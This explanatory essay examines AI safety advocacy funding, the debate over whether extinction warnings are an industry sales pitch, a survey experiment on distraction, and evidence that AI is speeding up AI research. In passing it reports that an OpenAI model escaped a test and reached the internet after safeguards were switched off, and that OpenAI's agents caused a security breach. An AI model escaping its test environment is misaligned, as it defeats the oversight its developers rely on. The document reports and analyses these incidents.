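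Critics of the influencer campaign also made an error. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) names OpenAI and Palantir as funders in its title, but both companies deny giving any money. According to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*, OpenAI says it has no corporate affiliation with either group, and Palantir says it has not contributed. Brockman and Lonsdale gave their own money, which links the groups to the two companies but is not corporate funding.

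Build American AI has also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that by early March 2026 the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, or about a dollar per supporter if the advertisements produced the whole list. Many of the supporters are probably real people, but submitting an email address to help America "beat China" shows little about their opinion of AI regulation. Transformer is a Tarbell project funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, so it has a side in this dispute, but its figures come from Google and Meta's advertising data, which readers can check. The article also criticises Public First Action, which favours regulation, for claiming to fight "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic.

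### Sums that measure different things

Each side likes to describe the other as vastly richer. The totals they quote seldom measure the same thing.

| Who | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $140 million | Contributions and promises |
| Leading the Future | More than $31 million | Money left at the end of June 2026 |
| AI safety groups and donors | $48 million | Spending on election races by mid-October 2026 |
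| Tarbell Center | $26 million | Grants received from 2022 to 2026 |
| OpenAI, for the Lenfest Institute | $10 million | One new promise, half of it in product credits |

Only the third row measures spending, so comparing it with the first row doesn't show that the industry outspent its critics by three to one, and comparing it with the second doesn't show that the critics outspent the industry. Donors can also withdraw promised money. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI's staff, and that groups favouring faster AI development had spent less than their opponents expected.

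Published estimates of the safety movement's funding are larger. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI. He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion from a few donors to efforts to study or reduce existential risk, according to Fortune (2025). That total includes research as well as persuasion. In an article about how much "doomers" were spending, the New York Post later reported that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. The same article said that about $611 million of this, roughly a tenth, had gone to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's presentation deceptive.

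### One funder behind several voices

Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, Tarbell fellows who write for newspapers, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents. A reader who sees an article or report from each may take them for three independent sources. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood at $36 million.

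If Redwood examines computer logs and a reporter with the same funder interviews OpenAI's staff, they have gathered different evidence, and each piece counts. They are more independent than Greenberg's four supportive papers, which all came from one laboratory and were close to one source. A shared funder matters more when the people it funds offer opinions, because a funder can change the mix of opinions the public hears without changing anybody's mind.

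In a hypothetical example, 100 reporters want to cover AI, and 30 of them think extinction is a serious danger. A donor who shares that worry funds eight of the 30 and two of the other 70. All ten write what they believe, but their readers will see worried reporters outnumber the others four to one, even though they are a minority of the 100. A donor with the opposite view could mislead readers just as badly in the other direction.

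Evidence of funding is a reason to check whether a claim has support from people the donor did not choose. It does not show that a reporter was influenced, because donors look for people who already agree with them, and a funded reporter might have held the same views without the money. It also does not show that the claim is false, since people pay to spread true claims too.

Donors can also have mixed interests. Coefficient Giving funds critics of the AI industry, but Stan reports that much of its future money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings, so it also stands to gain from the industry's success. Daniel Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, told the Post that safety advocates do not raise the alarm in order to help AI companies, but he sees a real risk that many are "too cozy" with them.

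### Whether paid messages persuade

View counts don't measure changes in belief, and there seems to be no published experiment testing whether sponsored videos change viewers' minds. The closest is a claim about a chatbot that argues AI poses an extinction risk. AIGSI × AISGF, an advocacy group, reports that users who arrived through advertisements moved, on average, nearly halfway towards "Completely changed my mind". But these users had chosen to click and keep talking, they judged their own change of mind, and the group describes no comparison with people who never used the chatbot.

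A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show the SciShow episode to half of a random sample and an unrelated episode to the rest, then ask both halves about AI a month later. Until someone does this, neither ControlAI's claim that its sponsorships work nor Sacks's claim that donors manufactured public distrust has a good basis. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, even after donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. This counts only slightly against Sacks, because most of that money had gone towards persuading elite institutions and the campaign to reach everyone else is recent.

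### What a reader needs to know

Viewers who see the word "sponsored" on a video learn that the creator was paid, but not whether the creator wrote the script. A more useful label would name the original donor and any intermediary agency, and state whether the sponsor supplied or approved the script. The video proposed to Hossenfelder and the SciShow episode might both be labeled "sponsored", although Hossenfelder would have been given a script and Green was free to disagree with his sponsor in public.

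NYU Ethics and Journalism's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* recommends a note at the bottom of every donor-funded news story with a link to the outlet's policy on independence, and further disclosure within some stories. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names the outlet's main funder and links to a list of the others, but a reader who arrives at a single article may never open that page. In its story about ControlAI, the Washington Post quoted an OpenAI executive blaming "doomers" for an attack on Sam Altman's home, and disclosed its content partnership with OpenAI in the same paragraph, where readers would see it.

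## The claim that extinction warnings are a sales pitch

Many critics suspect that the AI industry's best advertising is its own warnings about extinction, which reporters carry for free. They argue that investors will want a share of a product powerful enough to end civilisation. People worried about extinction may also think less about copyright or biased software. The claim that the warnings are a sales pitch is contested, as are the warnings themselves, and it has spread partly through repetition.

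### How criti-hype changed its meaning

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay criticising technology's critics. Yann LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised the essay in a post and summed up its target as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and so mirrors its promoters' hype. People inside the industry could therefore use the term against its critics too. The writer Cory Doctorow helped to popularise the term. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with Doctorow's example of the "mind-control ray", the inflated idea that Meta can make people buy almost anything. In that example, a critic who warns that Facebook controls minds is repeating what Mark Zuckerberg tells investors.

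In 2023 writers began to direct the accusation at the companies rather than the critics. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued that talk of doom suited OpenAI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quoted his column and added that "the paranoia is the marketing". The Nation also cited Merchant, and asked why Sam Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over regulation if AI was really so dangerous. VICE discussed AI doom with Vinsel on a podcast.

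By October 2026, the new meaning of criti-hype had become its definition. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, defines the term as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". A reporter can test Vinsel's version by checking whether a product does what its maker says, but testing Jones's version also requires evidence of what the maker intended.

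### What the critics argued in 2026

In December 1953 American cigarette companies agreed to answer the evidence on smoking by asking for more research. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that AI executives have a new strategy of talking up future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. His precedent is Elon Musk, who he says promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California. Kayser-Bril doubts that the AI executives agreed on anything in secret and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

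His history makes the warnings look more like the work of AI companies than they were. He describes the March 2023 pause letter as a call by executives, and writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the one-sentence statement that May. Non-profits organised both, and academics were prominent among the signatories.

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), technology journalist Karl Bode argues that doom talk serves four purposes: it exaggerates what the software can do, prepares the ground for laws that protect incumbents, distances executives from their bad decisions, and distracts the public from less fantastical problems. He blames the press at least as much as the companies, because doom stories bring in clicks without challenging anyone powerful.

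Other critics' arguments don't depend on the companies being insincere. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a column for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of extinction is convenient for executives whether or not they believe it. She finds the timing suspicious because the September warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails.

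In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith, but complains that interviewers did not press them. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the OpenAI model that had recently broken out of a test. Ball also objects to reports that this model had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On that account, the story was about a company's poor security, and reporting it as a rebellion understated the company's responsibility.

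These writers are making up to four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies warn in order to profit | Internal plans to use warnings as publicity | Warnings that cost the speaker, or that the company plays down |
| Warnings raise profits or win favourable rules | Better sales or softer laws than in similar cases without a warning | Lost business or stricter laws |
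| Warnings distract from present harms | Less attention to those harms when warnings increase | Attention to both rising together |
| The warnings are false | Good reason to think people could control far more capable AI | Tests and incidents in which control fails |

The critics disagree most about whether the danger is real. Bode calls the warnings false and Ball calls them fantasies, while Serazio allows that the risks can be real. Jones writes that the existential threat is "very real" and gives the example of rogue AI building biological weapons.

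### Whether the companies mean it

Fear of superintelligent machines is older than the AI companies, although they may have found it useful later. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* mentions Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Neither man was selling AI, so these examples fit badly with the article's own subtitle, which calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

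Some people have also given the warning at a financial cost to themselves. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested, and Fortune (2026) counts his departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. This is good evidence that employees are sincere, but weaker evidence that their employers are, because a company could benefit from a sincere employee's alarm.

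Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he endorsed Coxon's warning, weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Axios reported that many people saw his post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate fear marketing. A statement is poor evidence for either reading if observers can't tell whether it is a gaffe that hurts the company or marketing that helps it.

The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly dismissed or played down the risk of extinction, though all of their companies would gain from a reputation for powerful technology. If fear sold AI well, more companies would use it. This argument has less force against Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company and so has more to gain than its rivals if people believe AI is dangerous.

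The lobbying record is stronger evidence for the critics. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill. A company can believe in a danger and still think a particular law is bad, but warning in general terms while resisting binding rules is what one would expect from a company that wanted attention without regulation. OpenAI's record fits that description better than Anthropic's, since Anthropic has also given money to a political group that favours regulation. Critics reply that supporting regulation can also be self-interested, because a large company can afford to comply with rules that would put a small one out of business.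 The Nation made this objection in 2023 to Altman's proposal that only firms able to invest in AI safety should be allowed to develop AI.

Another way to check motive is to compare what a company says in public with what it says in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) does this for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which the outside evaluator METR read, gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

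A company using fear to advertise its power would have published the more dramatic wording. But Anthropic had a reason to sound modest, because faster acceleration could trigger a threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The episode is a reason to read Anthropic's statements sceptically, but the suspicion here is that the company told the public too little.

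Statements to investors offer another way to test the claim. A company may include warnings in them only out of legal caution, but it can also use them to boast. In an October securities filing, Anthropic told investors that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic could impress investors with its technology without mentioning extinction.

### Whether the warnings pay

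Several columnists treat the industry's growth as proof that fear works as marketing. Olson writes in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (2026) that the strategy has "worked brilliantly". According to the subtitle of *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), companies like Anthropic warn about AI and then "rake in tens of billions of dollars". The companies did issue warnings and make money, but the warnings did not necessarily cause their commercial success.

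Revenue and share prices do not show whether extinction warnings help sell AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings, tenfold. Anthropic's popular coding tool is a simpler explanation for its faster growth. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September alarm, which suggests that warnings hurt the companies, at least briefly. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's share sale that autumn was a blockbuster. In both cases, investors were responding to many things at once. An experiment could isolate the effect of a warning by showing it to some business customers before they choose between products, but no such study seems to exist.

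Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. His examples include advertisements that offer help with a book club, a child's fan letter and a eulogy. Companies that thought fear would win over consumers could have used it in these commercials. His argument is stronger when applied to investors and governments, who buy something different from what consumers buy.

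Kayser-Bril shows that official language about AI risk changed. He found no mention of societal collapse among the risks listed in American government documents from 2016 or European Commission documents from 2021. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

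The sequence is suggestive, but European leaders also wanted their own companies to catch up with American ones, which would explain softer rules even if extinction warnings played no part. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, including its rules against discriminatory systems. Drafts and lobbying records could show whether anyone used extinction as an argument for weakening it. Bode has made a testable prediction that protectionist AI laws will appear in 2027.

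### A test of the distraction claim

The argument that extinction warnings distract from current harms was common in 2023. CNN quoted the linguist Emily Bender saying that "imaginary science fiction scenarios" might let companies "get away with the data theft and exploitative practices for longer". Hanna and Bender made the argument in Scientific American, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. In an editorial, Nature told its readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* later disputed that editorial.

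Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, then ran an experiment, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. The first round, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

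One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about catastrophic risks from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants in the first round then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Participants in the third round rated all three.

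The table shows the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will appear significant by chance, so the last column uses the results they corrected for this.

| Rating | Round and scale | Change in points | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause catastrophe | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
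| AI can cause catastrophe | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harms | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harms | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
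| Immediate harms would have a large impact | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates rose, although only one rise was clear. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in how much participants thought immediate harms would matter, was the largest change, but it did not recur in the third, larger round. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that round's results. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and thought those harms were more likely.

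This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, where Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction. They also tested five headlines read in one sitting, which is much less exposure than a month of front-page coverage.

A more basic limit is that participants rating the risks didn't have to choose between them. A participant can give both extinction and deepfakes a nine out of ten, but an editor with one available reporter has to pick one, as does a legislature with limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction in its review of the experiment, which it says leaves questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention open.

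From 2022 to 2024, societal harms appeared in about seven times as many AI articles as extinction did, which suggests that extinction warnings crowd out little coverage of other harms over long periods. A week like the one after Coxon's resignation could be different. The evidence on legislatures is mainly anecdotal, and some of it points against crowding out. Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Researchers could test for crowding out by counting the hours that committees spend on each kind of harm before and after a prominent warning.

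### Why motive does not settle the truth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 30% of the time if it were not. A warning then triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Now suppose the reader learns that fear sells so well that the company would warn 90% of the time in either case. The warning is then not evidence either way, and the reader should go back to 10%. The sales motive doesn't justify going down to 1%, because that would require the company to be more likely to warn when the danger was not serious than when it was.

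The tobacco comparison works in the same way. Cigarette companies had a motive to deny that smoking was harmful, which was a reason to ignore their denials. Medical research showed that the denials were false.

Critics therefore need arguments about the danger itself, and some have them. Ball's complaint that nobody asked how Hubinger reached 10% is fair. Jones argues that technologists have raised false alarms before. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Failed predictions like that one are a reason to distrust confident predictions about timing.

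Bode weakens his dismissal by exaggerating the claim he is dismissing. He writes that there was "zero evidence" that software was about to become "hyper-sentient" and kill everyone. Coxon's thread was about what AI might be able to do by the end of the decade, and a machine could be dangerous without being sentient.

### The claim that there is no evidence of AI speeding up AI research

Jones also writes that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. If he means a loop that runs without people, he is right. But critics often use the phrase to deny that AI is speeding up AI research at all, and that was hard to defend by October 2026. Besides the August risk report, Anthropic had published an estimate in September that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work under human supervision, up from less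 than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, so a sceptic could reasonably want an outside assessment.

The METR study that led several forecasters to bring their dates forward came out on 5 November, after Jones and Bode had written. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

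METR has some record of independence. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evaluators also hadn't expected much acceleration. They were therefore not confirming something they already believed.

The weak point is secrecy, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to keep it from competitors. News reports then shortened the finding. AP (2026) opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That sentence gave no range and did not mention well-specified tasks.

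Other results are less dramatic. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier pace. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than the October measurements, but it makes Google DeepMind a poor example to cite in support of the "no evidence" claim.

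The results of METR's own experiments with software developers have moved in the same direction. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer when they used AI. In an update, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the same group took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took only 4% less. METR thinks the true gain could be larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most.

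Faster coding also does not speed up research by the same amount. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has analysed this problem for Anthropic. For example, suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half choosing experiments and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the same work takes about 56% of a week, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Research would go only twice as fast even if coding took no time.

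AI also remains weakest at choosing and judging. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. A critic could therefore fairly say that the public evidence comes mainly from one company, is partly secret and covers tasks with clear answers, but the claim that there is "no evidence" is wrong.

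### The sales-pitch claim spreads by repetition too

Ball made his case in The New World on 14 September and again in Prospect on 7 October. Jones's essay appeared on Pull The Plug's website on 8 October, and he republished it in his own newsletter on 28 October with a note saying where it had first run. Earlier in 2026, Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* had tied doom talk to the coming share sales. Columnists are free to repeat themselves, but a reader who came across all of these pieces would have read only three writers.

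The experts overlap as well. Bender spoke to CNN and co-wrote the Scientific American essay in the first wave. In 2026 she appeared in a BBC article titled "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", and Tech Policy Lab (2026), a group at her university, reposted her quotations from it. Ball then quoted her in Prospect. She is a serious scholar who has studied language models for years, but her repeated appearances should count as one expert's view.

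Some contributions do add evidence. Mitchell explained that safeguards had been switched off in the OpenAI incident, which the phrase "gone rogue" had hidden, and Serazio examined the commercials themselves. Hoes and Gilardi went furthest by testing a claim that both sides had argued about for years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes a point that the marketing argument tends to leave out: laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them and may be warning about progress that outsiders cannot yet observe. Their staff therefore have a reason to speak early, though outsiders can still reasonably ask them for evidence.
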